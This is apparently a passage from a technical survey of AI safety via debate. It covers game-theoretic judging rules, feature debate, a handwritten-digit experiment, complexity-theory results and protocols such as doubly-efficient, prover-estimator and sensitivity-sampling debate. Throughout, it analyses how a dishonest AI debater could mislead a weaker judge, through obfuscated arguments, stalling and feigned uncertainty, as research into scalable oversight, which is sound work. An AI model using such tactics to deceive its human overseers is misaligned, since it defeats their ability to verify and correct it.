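| Guessing | 16 | 50% |
| Pro speaks alone | 4 | 87.5% |
| Both speak at once | 5 | 84.4% |
| Con replies to Pro | 3 | 90.6% |

Most of the judge's improvement over guessing comes from the evidence rather than from competition between debaters. A single self-interested speaker raises her accuracy from 50 to 87.5 percent. Adding an opponent raises it by about three more points if he speaks second, but lowers it by about three if both speak at the same time.

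### Why the strength of a reply depends on what it answers

Under the best rule, Pro wins if Pro cites Monday and Con replies with Wednesday, and also if Pro cites Wednesday and Con replies with Monday. Neither day counts as a good answer to the other, which is odd because the reports are all equally informative and independent of one another. Glazer and Rubinstein show that every optimal rule has at least one pair of arguments like this.

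The judge also learns from what Con leaves out. When Pro cites Monday's report, Con wins if he replies with Tuesday's. If he cites Wednesday's instead, the judge can infer that Tuesday's favours Pro. She then knows that Monday and Tuesday favour Pro and Wednesday favours Con, but Thursday and Friday could go either way. Pro has a majority in three of the four possible combinations of those two reports, so she is right to side with Pro.

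If Con replies with Tuesday, the judge can also infer something from Pro's opening. Pro would have opened with Wednesday if he held both Wednesday and Thursday, and with Friday if he held both Thursday and Friday. Five states are left, and Pro has a majority in only one of them. Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, point out that the judge therefore doesn't have to commit to the rule beforehand. If the debaters expect her to follow it, following it is also her best choice once they have spoken.

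People seem to judge replies in a similar way, preferring evidence close to what the opponent cited. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to answer an opponent who had cited Tuesday's report, when both Wednesday's and Thursday's reports supported the students' side. Of the 58 students, about 69 percent thought Wednesday's was the better reply. In another question, the opponent had shown that education was getting worse in Bangkok, and the students could cite an improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 percent. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78 percent of a second group chose Brussels. These surveys are small, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments. They suggest that preferring a nearby reply may not be a fallacy, because a debater who gives a distant one may have had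 nothing closer.

But real judges are unlikely to follow a rule as complicated as the one in the table. If the judge can distinguish only between Far Eastern cities and others, the best sequential rule requires Con to answer Pro's city with another from the same group, and it is wrong in seven of the 32 states. A rule with the same categories that requires Pro, speaking alone, to cite two cities from one group is wrong in only four, so hearing a reply is no longer an advantage when the judge has to keep her rule simple.

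A small change to what the debaters may say removes the errors. Pro names three days that he claims support him, without proving anything, and Con wins if he can produce a report that contradicts one of those claims. If three days do support Pro, he names them and Con has no report to contradict him. If not, at least one of the claims is false and Con can prove it. The judge reads at most one report and is always right. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this design only in passing, because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments that are themselves pieces of evidence. It is closer to what Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, where one debater makes a broad claim and the other chooses where the judge should look.

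### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey study longer exchanges of evidence in a model they call *feature debate*. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The debaters are asked for a quantity *f*, which depends on some of the features and also lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, *f* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time for *N* rounds, so the judge sees 2*N* features. The judge can check one feature per debate, so a debater never gains by lying about a feature, as in the game with the photograph of a cat or a dog.

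The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is. After the debate, she takes the average value of *f* over all the worlds that fit what she has seen:

*f̂* = E[*f* | the revealed features].

She does this correctly, except that she treats the features as if nobody had selected them. Unlike the judge in the television example, she therefore infers nothing from what the debaters leave out.

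If the debaters answer *a*₁ and *a*₂ and the judge's estimate is *f̂*, the first debater's payoff is |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|, which is how much closer the estimate is to his answer than to his opponent's. The debater with the higher answer therefore tries to push the estimate up, and the other tries to push it down.

In a small example with one round, a hallway light is on if exactly one of its two switches is up. The judge thinks each switch has a 10 percent chance of being up, independently of the other, so she starts with an 18 percent estimate that the light is on. In fact both switches are up and the light is off, so the right answer is 0. Seeing one switch up would raise her estimate to 90 percent, and seeing both up would lower it to 0. A debater can also waste a turn by revealing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the wall.

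If the debater who wants a high estimate goes first, he shouldn't show a switch, because his opponent would show the other one. So he talks about the wall, his opponent does too, and the estimate stays at 18 percent. If he goes second, he can always get the estimate to 90 percent by showing a switch if his opponent talked about the wall, or talking about the wall if his opponent showed a switch.

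These two outcomes are the bounds on the judge's final estimate under optimal play. With *i*₁, *i*₂ and so on for the features revealed in turn, they are

lower bound = max over *i*₁ of min over *i*₂ … of *f̂*

upper bound = min over *i*₁ of max over *i*₂ … of *f̂*.

Kovařík and Carey prove that if the debaters speak in random order, the optimal answers are exactly those between these bounds. In the example, every answer from 18 to 90 percent is optimal, but the true answer is outside that range. The largest error possible under optimal play is the distance from the truth to the farther bound, which is 90 percentage points here.

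A second round would fix this, because either debater could then show both switches without the other's help. In general, if *f* depends on no more than *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them in *N* rounds. Both bounds then equal the truth, and the only optimal answer is the correct one. As with the naive tenant, the judge gets this guarantee without considering the debaters' motives.

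The guarantee no longer holds if *f* depends on even one more feature. With *N* + 1 relevant features, the error on some questions reaches 1, the maximum, in the worst possible world. On others, the error averages ½ over all worlds.

### Three kinds of hard question

Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question on which feature debate does badly, each resembling a way real debates go wrong.

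Some questions require far more evidence from one side than from the other. One example is the claim that all 20 parts of an engine work. Con can disprove it in a single turn by showing a broken part, but Pro has to show all 20 parts to prove it. If the debate lasts 19 rounds and Con talks about something else, Pro can show only 19. A judge who expects any given part to work with probability 10 percent would then give the claim a probability of only 10 percent, even though it is true. To get the maximum error of 1, Kovařík and Carey use continuous features and a claim that each feature takes one exact value. The judge gives such a claim zero probability until she has seen the last feature.

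Parity questions cause a different problem. Imagine a light with 20 switches that is on if an odd number of them are up, and a judge who thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down. After seeing 19 switches, she still thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the light is on, because the answer depends on the last one. If the debate is too short for one debater to reveal all 20 alone, either debater can keep her at 50 percent by not helping the other reveal them. Both debaters then do best to answer 50 percent, which is wrong by ½ whether the light is on or off. If she instead thinks switches are almost never up, but all 20 are, each new switch she sees reverses her opinion. She is confident after every argument and ends up agreeing with whoever spoke last.

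The third kind of question lets a dishonest debater stall. Con reveals an unlikely problem with Pro's case, and Pro can answer it only by revealing an equally unlikely fix. For example, Con might show that a patient in a drug trial collapsed, and Pro would have to show that this patient had taken someone else's pills. The fix cancels out the problem, so the right answer doesn't change, but Pro has used up a turn. Con can then do the same with other patients. Stalling works even better if each problem takes several facts to explain away. Unlike with an argument too complex for anyone to refute, the honest debater here always has the refutation and lacks only the time to give it.

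Feature debate probably makes the engine question look harder than it needs to be, because the debaters can't make general claims that commit them to anything. Otherwise, Pro could assert that all 20 parts work and challenge Con to name a broken one, as in the television example. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this limitation and say that such claims and commitments seem critical for debate to succeed.

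### The last-mover advantage as a warning sign

In the hallway example, the result depends heavily on who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey use this dependence as a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the debaters give two different optimal answers, the second speaker gains an expected payoff equal to the distance between the answers. This advantage can be as large as the gap between the bounds. The error is at least half of that gap, since even a truth exactly in the middle is that far from both ends. The hallway gap is 72 percentage points, so an observer who knew nothing about the switches could tell that the error might be 36 points or more.

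A practical check is to run the debate in both orders. If switching the order changes the debaters' payoffs a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Tossing a coin for the order makes the debate fair to the debaters, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

A small difference between the two speaking orders does not mean that the error is small. In the engine debate that is one round too short, Con can stall until the debate ends whether he speaks first or last. In the parity debate with evenly balanced switches, the judge stays at 50 percent in either order. Both debates have a last-mover advantage of zero but a large error. Kovařík and Carey note that anchoring and framing may favor whoever speaks first, so the test could also mislead with human judges.

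### When pieces of evidence simply add up

Feature debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the items in a list of pros and cons. It is convenient to measure such evidence in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds that the claim is true. Even odds are 0, positive numbers mean the claim is more likely true than false, and negative numbers mean the reverse. When pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the answer, the judge can combine them by adding their strengths on this scale. An argument of strength 1.0 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and one of strength 2.0 by about 7.4.

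Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Two arguments support the claim, with strengths 2.0 and 0.5, and three oppose it, each with strength 1.0. The full evidence comes to 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5, so the correct probability is 38 percent. Each debater presents its strongest remaining argument in every round.

| Rounds | Total for the claim | Total against | Log-odds | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
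| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 38% |

In the third round, the debater for the claim has run out of arguments and says something irrelevant. A judge who had to decide after one or two rounds would have chosen the wrong side. Short debates favour the side whose evidence is concentrated in a few strong arguments, even if the other side has more evidence in total.

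The order of speaking makes no difference here, because a sum is the same in any order. The only optimal answer for both debaters is therefore the estimate that the judge will end up with. After one round that answer is 73 percent, which is 35 percentage points too high, and swapping the speakers would not reveal the error.

The judge can also use the strength of each debater's last argument to decide whether to keep listening. If debaters present their best arguments first, a debater's next argument can't be stronger than his last. After two rounds, the opponent's last argument had a strength of 1.0, so his next could move her from 0.5 to −0.5, and she should allow a third round. If she also knows that only five relevant arguments exist, she can work out that the right answer lies between −0.5 and 1.5, or between 38 and 82 percent.

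Kovařík and Carey also consider arguments that reveal a feature gradually, for example by giving the city a person lives in before the street. If some features matter much less than others, and small changes in features never affect the answer much, the debate gets close to the truth long before the judge knows everything. This doesn't hold for parity questions, where a single switch can reverse the answer.

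### An early test with handwritten digits

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran an experiment with a game very similar to feature debate. The debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One debater had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of six in one version and four in the other. They could not misreport a pixel, and they could reveal only pixels that were part of the writing.

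The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. On its own, it was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 48.2 percent with four. In the debate, it scored the two disputed digits, and the higher-scoring one won. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each debater's pixels. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge directly, so the experiment tested something close to optimal play.

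The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four. In this version, the liar had to name a wrong digit at the start and stick to it. The researchers let the liar try all nine wrong digits on each picture and counted the picture as a win for the liar if any of them worked. In a second version, the liar named nothing in advance and won if the judge favoured any wrong digit at the end.

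| Pixels | Liar names a digit first | Honest debater moves first | Liar moves first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% |

Making the liar commit to one answer raised accuracy by about 14 points with six pixels and 25 with four. The results also fit the idea that a last-mover advantage is a warning sign. The honest debater always did better when moving second, but only by about three points when the liar had to commit. Without the commitment, the gap was 14 points with six pixels and 17 with four, and accuracy was much lower.

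The rise from 59.4 to 88.9 percent overstates what debate added, because the two figures come from different tasks. In the first, the judge chooses among ten digits using random pixels, while in the second it chooses between two digits, one of which is certainly correct. The version without commitment is a closer comparison because the judge still considers all ten digits. There, debate improves accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. But the baseline is still random pixels, so the result doesn't show whether the judge would have done better or worse with a single debater choosing all the pixels.

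Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters could not reveal blank pixels. Without them, the honest debater could not refute a false 8 by showing a gap where an 8 would have a line. Verified quotations from a story have a similar weakness, because no single passage can prove that something never happens in the story.

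### Senders who commit in advance

In the models so far, debaters see the facts and then decide what to reveal. Economists also study *Bayesian persuasion*, in which a sender must choose a disclosure policy before knowing the facts, like a drug company that registers a trial and must publish the result. A sender who commits to a policy may still reveal little, since a company can commit to a trial that would make any drug look good.

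According to *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026), Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that the effect of competition on how much such senders reveal depends on the information environment, which roughly means the kinds of signal each sender can choose.

Teja and colleagues analyse a case in which each sender knows only part of the truth. The senders are two sellers, each with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each commits to a policy for describing his own product. The buyer gains as much from a good product as she loses from a bad one. She buys the product that looks better if it has at least an even chance of being good, and tosses a coin if the two look the same.

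If both sellers are honest, each makes a sale 37.5 percent of the time. A seller who always calls his product good tells the buyer nothing, but he sells whenever his honest rival admits to having a bad product, which happens half the time. Honesty by both sellers is therefore not an equilibrium, because either could sell more often by always calling his product good.

The buyer can restore honesty by committing to a rule before the sellers choose their policies. For instance, she can buy from a seller with a probability equal to the chance that only his product is good, plus half the chance that both are. The seller who calls everything good is then back to 37.5 percent. Teja and colleagues prove that rules of this type make honesty an equilibrium for any initial beliefs that rule nothing out. They also prove that this particular rule gives the buyer the best possible payoff when both sellers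 are honest.

But under this rule, a seller's chance of making a sale is 37.5 percent whatever policy he chooses, so he gains nothing by being honest either. The setting also lacks one of the main protections in a debate, which is that two debaters who know the same facts can expose each other's lies. Each seller knows only about his own product.

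## What a judge with little time can verify

Feature debate gives the judge a guarantee only if one debater could show her everything relevant, which no debater could do with a proof of ten thousand steps. But debaters can make claims about material she never sees, as when Pro names three days that favour a television channel and leaves Con to contradict one of them. Computer scientists have studied what a judge can verify this way, using models in which one debater makes a large claim, the two debaters narrow the dispute to a small part of it, and the judge checks only that part.

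### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million. The right number is 78,498, but the judge only has time to do some addition and test whether a single number is prime. She asks Alice how many of the primes are below 500,000 and how many are above. Alice's two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob, who disputes the claim, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in half and give a figure for each half. After 20 halvings, only one number is left. Alice has now claimed either that it is prime or that it isn't, and the judge tests it.

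If Alice had given the right total, she could also have given the right figure for every smaller range, and Bob would have lost wherever he pointed. But when a total is wrong, the figure for at least one half of the range must be wrong too. The game therefore goes differently depending on whether the claim is true, even though the judge never counts the primes.

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to illustrate a theorem about *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a *polynomial* amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Counting primes one at a time meets this condition. Each extra digit multiplies the number of steps by ten, but the computer has to store only the number it has reached and the count so far. Working out who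 can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves is also in PSPACE.

According to the theorem, for any question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge who gets the right answer if both debaters play optimally. The proof builds up from simpler cases. Working alone, a fast judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. With one debater, she can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudokus. With two debaters, Alice and Bob, she can settle whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply from Bob, and each further turn lets her settle questions that depend on a longer exchange. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, she can settle every question in PSPACE.

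The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice gives the state of the system at the end and halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the simulation is deterministic.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice has to know the number of primes in every range, and Bob has to know which of her figures is wrong. If Bob can't count primes either, he can only guess which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues describe the link with PSPACE as an analogy, and they don't expect trainable systems to answer every question in the class. The analogy leads them to hope that the debaters' abilities, rather than the judge's, will limit what debate can do.

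### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems before judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know it isn't prime. Suppose Alice claims that it is. If it had factors, one of them would be no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers up to the square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. If he could reliably say which,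 he could repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges until he had the factor, but nobody knows how to find the factor in a reasonable time. He can only guess, with a one in a thousand chance of being right. If Alice then divides the range he picked into another thousand, his chance of picking correctly both times is one in a million.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that doesn't depend on prime numbers. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She then argues that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one step is false, but only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which. She can defend each step the same way, with a new statement. After ten rounds, her argument has 1,024 steps. Exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them.

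A judge faced with an argument like this has no good rule to follow. Suppose it has 1,000 steps, all of them correct if the argument is honest and all but one correct if it is obfuscated. Checking ten steps at random would find the flaw 1 percent of the time, and she would have to check 950 to find it 95 percent of the time. Bob can honestly say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. Whether or not Alice's claim is true, she nearly always wins if the judge accepts every argument in which Bob fails to show an error, and nearly always loses if the judge rejects every long argument in which Bob says there is one. Under either rule, *t* and *f* are almost equal, so the judge learns almost nothing from the debate.

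Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 argument would really trouble a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are known to be hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they studied, and the honest arguments were not obviously simpler. One honest argument was less than half written out at about 30 steps, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure about a step to side with the honest debater. This evidence is informal, since they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

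Their explanation is that people often know things for reasons they can't spell out step by step. An experienced physicist may be sure of an answer because she has seen many similar problems. An argument that a layperson can follow is likely to be structured quite differently from her own reasoning, so the physicist's experience may not help her find a mistake in it.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to search thoroughly or robust enough that it would take many errors to overturn it. For debaters with polynomial computing time, this reduces what debate can settle from PSPACE to *MA*, roughly the class of questions whose answers have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The protocols that computer scientists have proposed since then each rely on one of these two conditions.

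### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relies on arguments that the debaters can search thoroughly. One debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other names one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is *doubly efficient* because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and can win even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge needs far less computation, and the number of human judgements does not depend on the argument's length.

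Obfuscation fails here because Alice has to write out every part of her argument in small steps, which Bob can check one by one until he finds the false one. In the RSA-2048 example, she would have to write out a division for every possible factor, and there are far too many for her to finish.

One intended use is training a model to draft contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Human raters could not read every contract in full, so with this kind of debate they would see only a few sentences from each, however long it was.

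The judge saves more reading if the debaters can use *cross-examination*, which Barnes and Christiano had proposed earlier as a remedy for vague claims. Bob questions a copy of Alice that can't see anything said after the statement he is asking about, so a dishonest Alice can't change what she meant to suit a later objection. This is difficult to arrange with people, but with a language model it only requires removing the later messages from its input.

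Many steps in a real argument depend on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this judgement as a *black box*: debaters and judges can get its answers but can't see how it reaches them. The debaters predict what people would say, and the judge asks people about the disputed step. For example, a researcher might ask Alice to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and to leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and predicts that 75 percent of people would find a flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, raters read the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

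Small errors in such predictions can add up. If Alice shifts a thousand predictions by a tenth of a percentage point each, no single step looks wrong, but the conclusion might change completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit, *K*, on how much errors can grow. If every prediction is off by at most δ, the probability of reaching a given conclusion changes by at most *K*δ. The number of human judgements then grows with the square of *K*, but not with the length of the argument.

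The number of human judgments can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, a disputed step goes to human raters roughly 20 million times even when *K* is 1, because the protocol has to detect very small errors. A practical version would have to tolerate larger errors.

The method's main limitation is that the complete argument has to exist in a form that people could check given enough time. A model that wrote a large program would have to explain why every part of it works, including parts that nobody doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they may overestimate the debaters' ability, since each debater has to predict human judgement very accurately at every step. Their method gives up the 2018 idea of following a single path through a tree of arguments too large to write down.

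### Putting a probability on each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the tree but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. They repeat this until they reach something the judge can check. Alice earns more the further Bob's estimate is from the truth, if she has the direction right, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

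In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can defeat the obfuscated argument by being honest about his uncertainty. He can say that each of the 1,000 ranges has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever range she picks, his estimate is almost certainly off by only 0.1 percentage points, and she earns almost nothing.

The harder task is to stop a dishonest Bob from using the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose Alice's claim is true, but Bob gives it only a 10 percent probability. Alice supports it with three sound tests, and the claim follows if any two are sound. If Bob gives the tests high probabilities, he contradicts his 10 percent, and Alice is paid for the inconsistency. To stay consistent, he could say there is a 90 percent chance that two of the three tests are unsound, without saying which two. He would then be giving each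 test only a 40 percent chance of being sound. This is 60 points too low, and Alice is paid for that error when the judge checks one of the tests.

Suppose instead that the claim rests on 100 steps, all correct and all necessary. Bob can say there is a 90 percent chance that exactly one step is wrong and that he has no idea which. This gives each step a 99.1 percent chance of being correct. These estimates are consistent with his original 10 percent, and each is off by only 0.9 percentage points. Alice has told the truth but still earns almost nothing, because an honest Bob would give much the same answer to an obfuscated argument.

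These examples differ in their *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong. The number ρ is therefore the most that doubt about the subclaims can be multiplied in the conclusion. With three tests, 60 points of doubt about each produced 90 points of doubt about the claim, so ρ is 1.5. With 100 necessary steps, 0.9 points of doubt about each produced 90, so ρ is 100. The July 2026 version of the paper uses this definition to correct an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

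If Alice has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims, honesty guarantees her an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the debate. Payoffs grow by a factor of ρ each round, so her gain when Bob is caught exceeds her earlier losses to him. If she often lies, a suitable Bob can keep her average payoff below the honest level. Developers could therefore tell from her payoff whether training had worked.

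If every argument Alice can find for a true claim is unstable, she loses. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims, but this is safer than accepting obfuscated ones. Requiring stable arguments could be a serious restriction in mathematics, where a proof usually needs every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters might write mathematical subclaims as computer-checkable proofs and use debate only for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

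The guarantee against lying is limited because the right strategy for Bob depends on what Alice does. This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by starting with even odds and correcting his estimates wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. These corrections require the true answers, so nobody could carry out the construction. The proof shows that a good enough strategy for Bob exists, but training would still have to find it.

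Bob's strategy can also take a lot of computation, because its size grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims Alice makes at each level. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. Finally, the guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice may still win with a false answer to a particular one.

### Checking a sample of the evidence

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a simpler protocol that works for the same kind of stable arguments. Suppose Alice falsely claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support a certain conclusion, and cites 66 that she says do. Since no more than 49 really do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't have to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one quarter, of finding a paper she has misreported.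 Li and colleagues do the calculation with fractions of the literature. Alice cites two thirds of all papers and must have misreported at least a sixth of all papers, so Bob's chance is at least ⅙ ÷ ⅔ = ¼.

If Alice claims instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single misreported paper would make her wrong. Checking one of the 50 at random would find the error only one time in 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain. The protocol lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she then loses at once, even if all 50 papers do support her. This gives her a reason to look for an argument with more room for error.

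The judge may still find it too hard to decide whether a paper supports the conclusion. Alice then has to break this claim down further, for example into claims about the paper's individual analyses, and Bob samples again. If the claim he is following is false, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim at the next level. After *d* levels, his chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check is therefore at least 4^(−*d*).

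| Levels | Chance that one debate exposes the lie | Debates needed for a 95% chance | Claims at the bottom of the full tree, with 99 branches each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3,067 | 9.5 billion |

In this model, an honest Alice with a sound argument never loses, so a single loss shows that she was dishonest or her argument was unsound. The number of debates grows quickly with the tree's depth, but far more slowly than the tree's size.

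Bob can sample evenly in the literature example because all 66 papers matter equally. For other arguments, he gives each subclaim a weight. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all their answers would overturn the conclusion. Bob chooses the weights so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is the *fractional block sensitivity*, the same ρ that measures stability. Bob then picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

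This works because Alice's false answers always form a sensitive block, since correcting all of them would change her false conclusion to the true one. Their combined weight is therefore at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. With 66 papers, any 17 form a sensitive block, so each paper has a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each paper is a sensitive block by itself, so each has a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

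The weights can also be unequal. Suppose a drug counts as effective if its main trial is sound and at least two of three smaller trials agree. The main trial alone is a sensitive block, and so is any pair of the smaller ones. The best weights are 1 for the main trial and ½ for each of the others, so ρ is 2.5. Bob should check the main trial 40 percent of the time and each smaller trial 20 percent of the time. However Alice lies, he has at least a 40 percent chance of checking a trial she misreported.

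Bob has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on its parts, but he doesn't have to know anything about which parts are true. An honest Bob only calculates some weights and makes a random choice. The judge could in principle do this herself, so she may not need him. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops methods of this general kind that have only one debater. According to Li and colleagues, one condition for these methods to work is that the answer survives errors in a small fraction of the human judgements. At a single level, this condition is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. A judge may therefore be able to catch lies in a robust argument by sampling it, without any competition between debaters.

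### Why honesty becomes a dominant strategy

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to adapt his strategy to Alice's, but here each debater has a strategy that works whatever the other does. If the claim is true and Alice has a stable argument for it, she can win every time by answering every subclaim correctly. Bob then has nothing false to pick, and he can't falsely object that her argument is too sensitive, because its sensitivity follows from a calculation. If the claim is false, Bob's sampling method exposes her with probability at least ρ^(−*d*), however she arranges her lies. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters on each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues argue that this should make training more stable.

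The advantage of honesty can be small, though. With five levels and ρ equal to 4, an honest Alice wins every debate, but the theorem allows a lying Alice to win up to 99.9 percent of them. Detecting the difference in training would take thousands of debates. The model also defines the judge's answers at the bottom of the tree as correct. If a real judge got 1 percent of them wrong at random, an honest Alice would lose 1 percent of her debates, which is ten times the guaranteed rate at which a five-level lie is exposed. A single loss would no longer prove that Alice lied, and the judge would have to compare loss rates over a very large number of debates.

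Honest play alone does not prevent unwanted disclosure. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among winning arguments according to what else those arguments reveal.

### What the lower bound rules out

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Their result applies when every step of an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and each claim at the bottom requires a separate human judgement. For an argument with *d* levels, the number of judgements Bob and the judge need then grows in proportion to ρ^*d*. With ρ equal to 4 and five levels, they need at least 922 judgements to be right 95 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true.

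The proof treats an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker that can see the whole tree of claims and question Alice freely. If the checker looks at only a few of the claims at the bottom, there must be some sensitive block that it rarely looks at. That block alone could make Alice's conclusion false, and the checker would usually see exactly what it would have seen if she had been right. More rounds of argument or a cleverer system of rewards can't solve this, because the checker would still be looking at too few of the bottom claims.

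The count includes both the questions the judge puts to actual people and Bob's predictions of what people would say. The lower bound is therefore compatible with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge may need to check only one step. Bob still has to search the written argument for that step, which takes longer as the argument grows.

The result depends on treating human judgement as a black box. A real Bob might know something about how people judge or where errors are likely. For example, if he knew that one laboratory's papers were often unreliable, he could check those first. Li and colleagues also suggest that a better protocol might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, or use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. In other areas of computer science, a verifier who can see the code that produces the answers can use much stronger methods of verification. Li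 and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could be used here, because the verifier would in effect have to read the code of human judgement. But they leave open whether an assumption weaker than a complete black box might help.

### How much of the debate the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits (single yes-or-no symbols) a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. They assume, as in 2018, that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

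In a method similar to doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, where each step combines two earlier bits into a new one. Bob then writes down the location of a step that he says is wrong. If there are a million steps, the location takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, the result Alice gave for that step, and the two bits that went into it, for a total of 23 bits. She then only has to check whether the step combines its inputs correctly.

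The number of bits grows slowly because doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit to the location. A computation with a trillion steps would require 43 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can use this method to decide exactly the questions in *PSPACE/poly*. This is PSPACE plus a limited amount of advice prepared in advance for each question length. The judge therefore needs to read very little to decide any question that debate can efficiently decide in theory.

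If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge provably has to read at least as many bits as the logarithm of the question's length, which is about 20 for a question of a million bits. Letting her choose at random what to read can lower this minimum by at most about three bits.

Checking a small number of bits can still take a person a lot of work. In this model, the last step is always trivial logic, like checking that "yes and no" comes to "no". In the caffeine example, the last step is deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. That answer is also a single bit, but a rater could need an afternoon to reach it and could still be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgement and debaters with limited computing power among the problems their model leaves open.

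## Experiments with human judges

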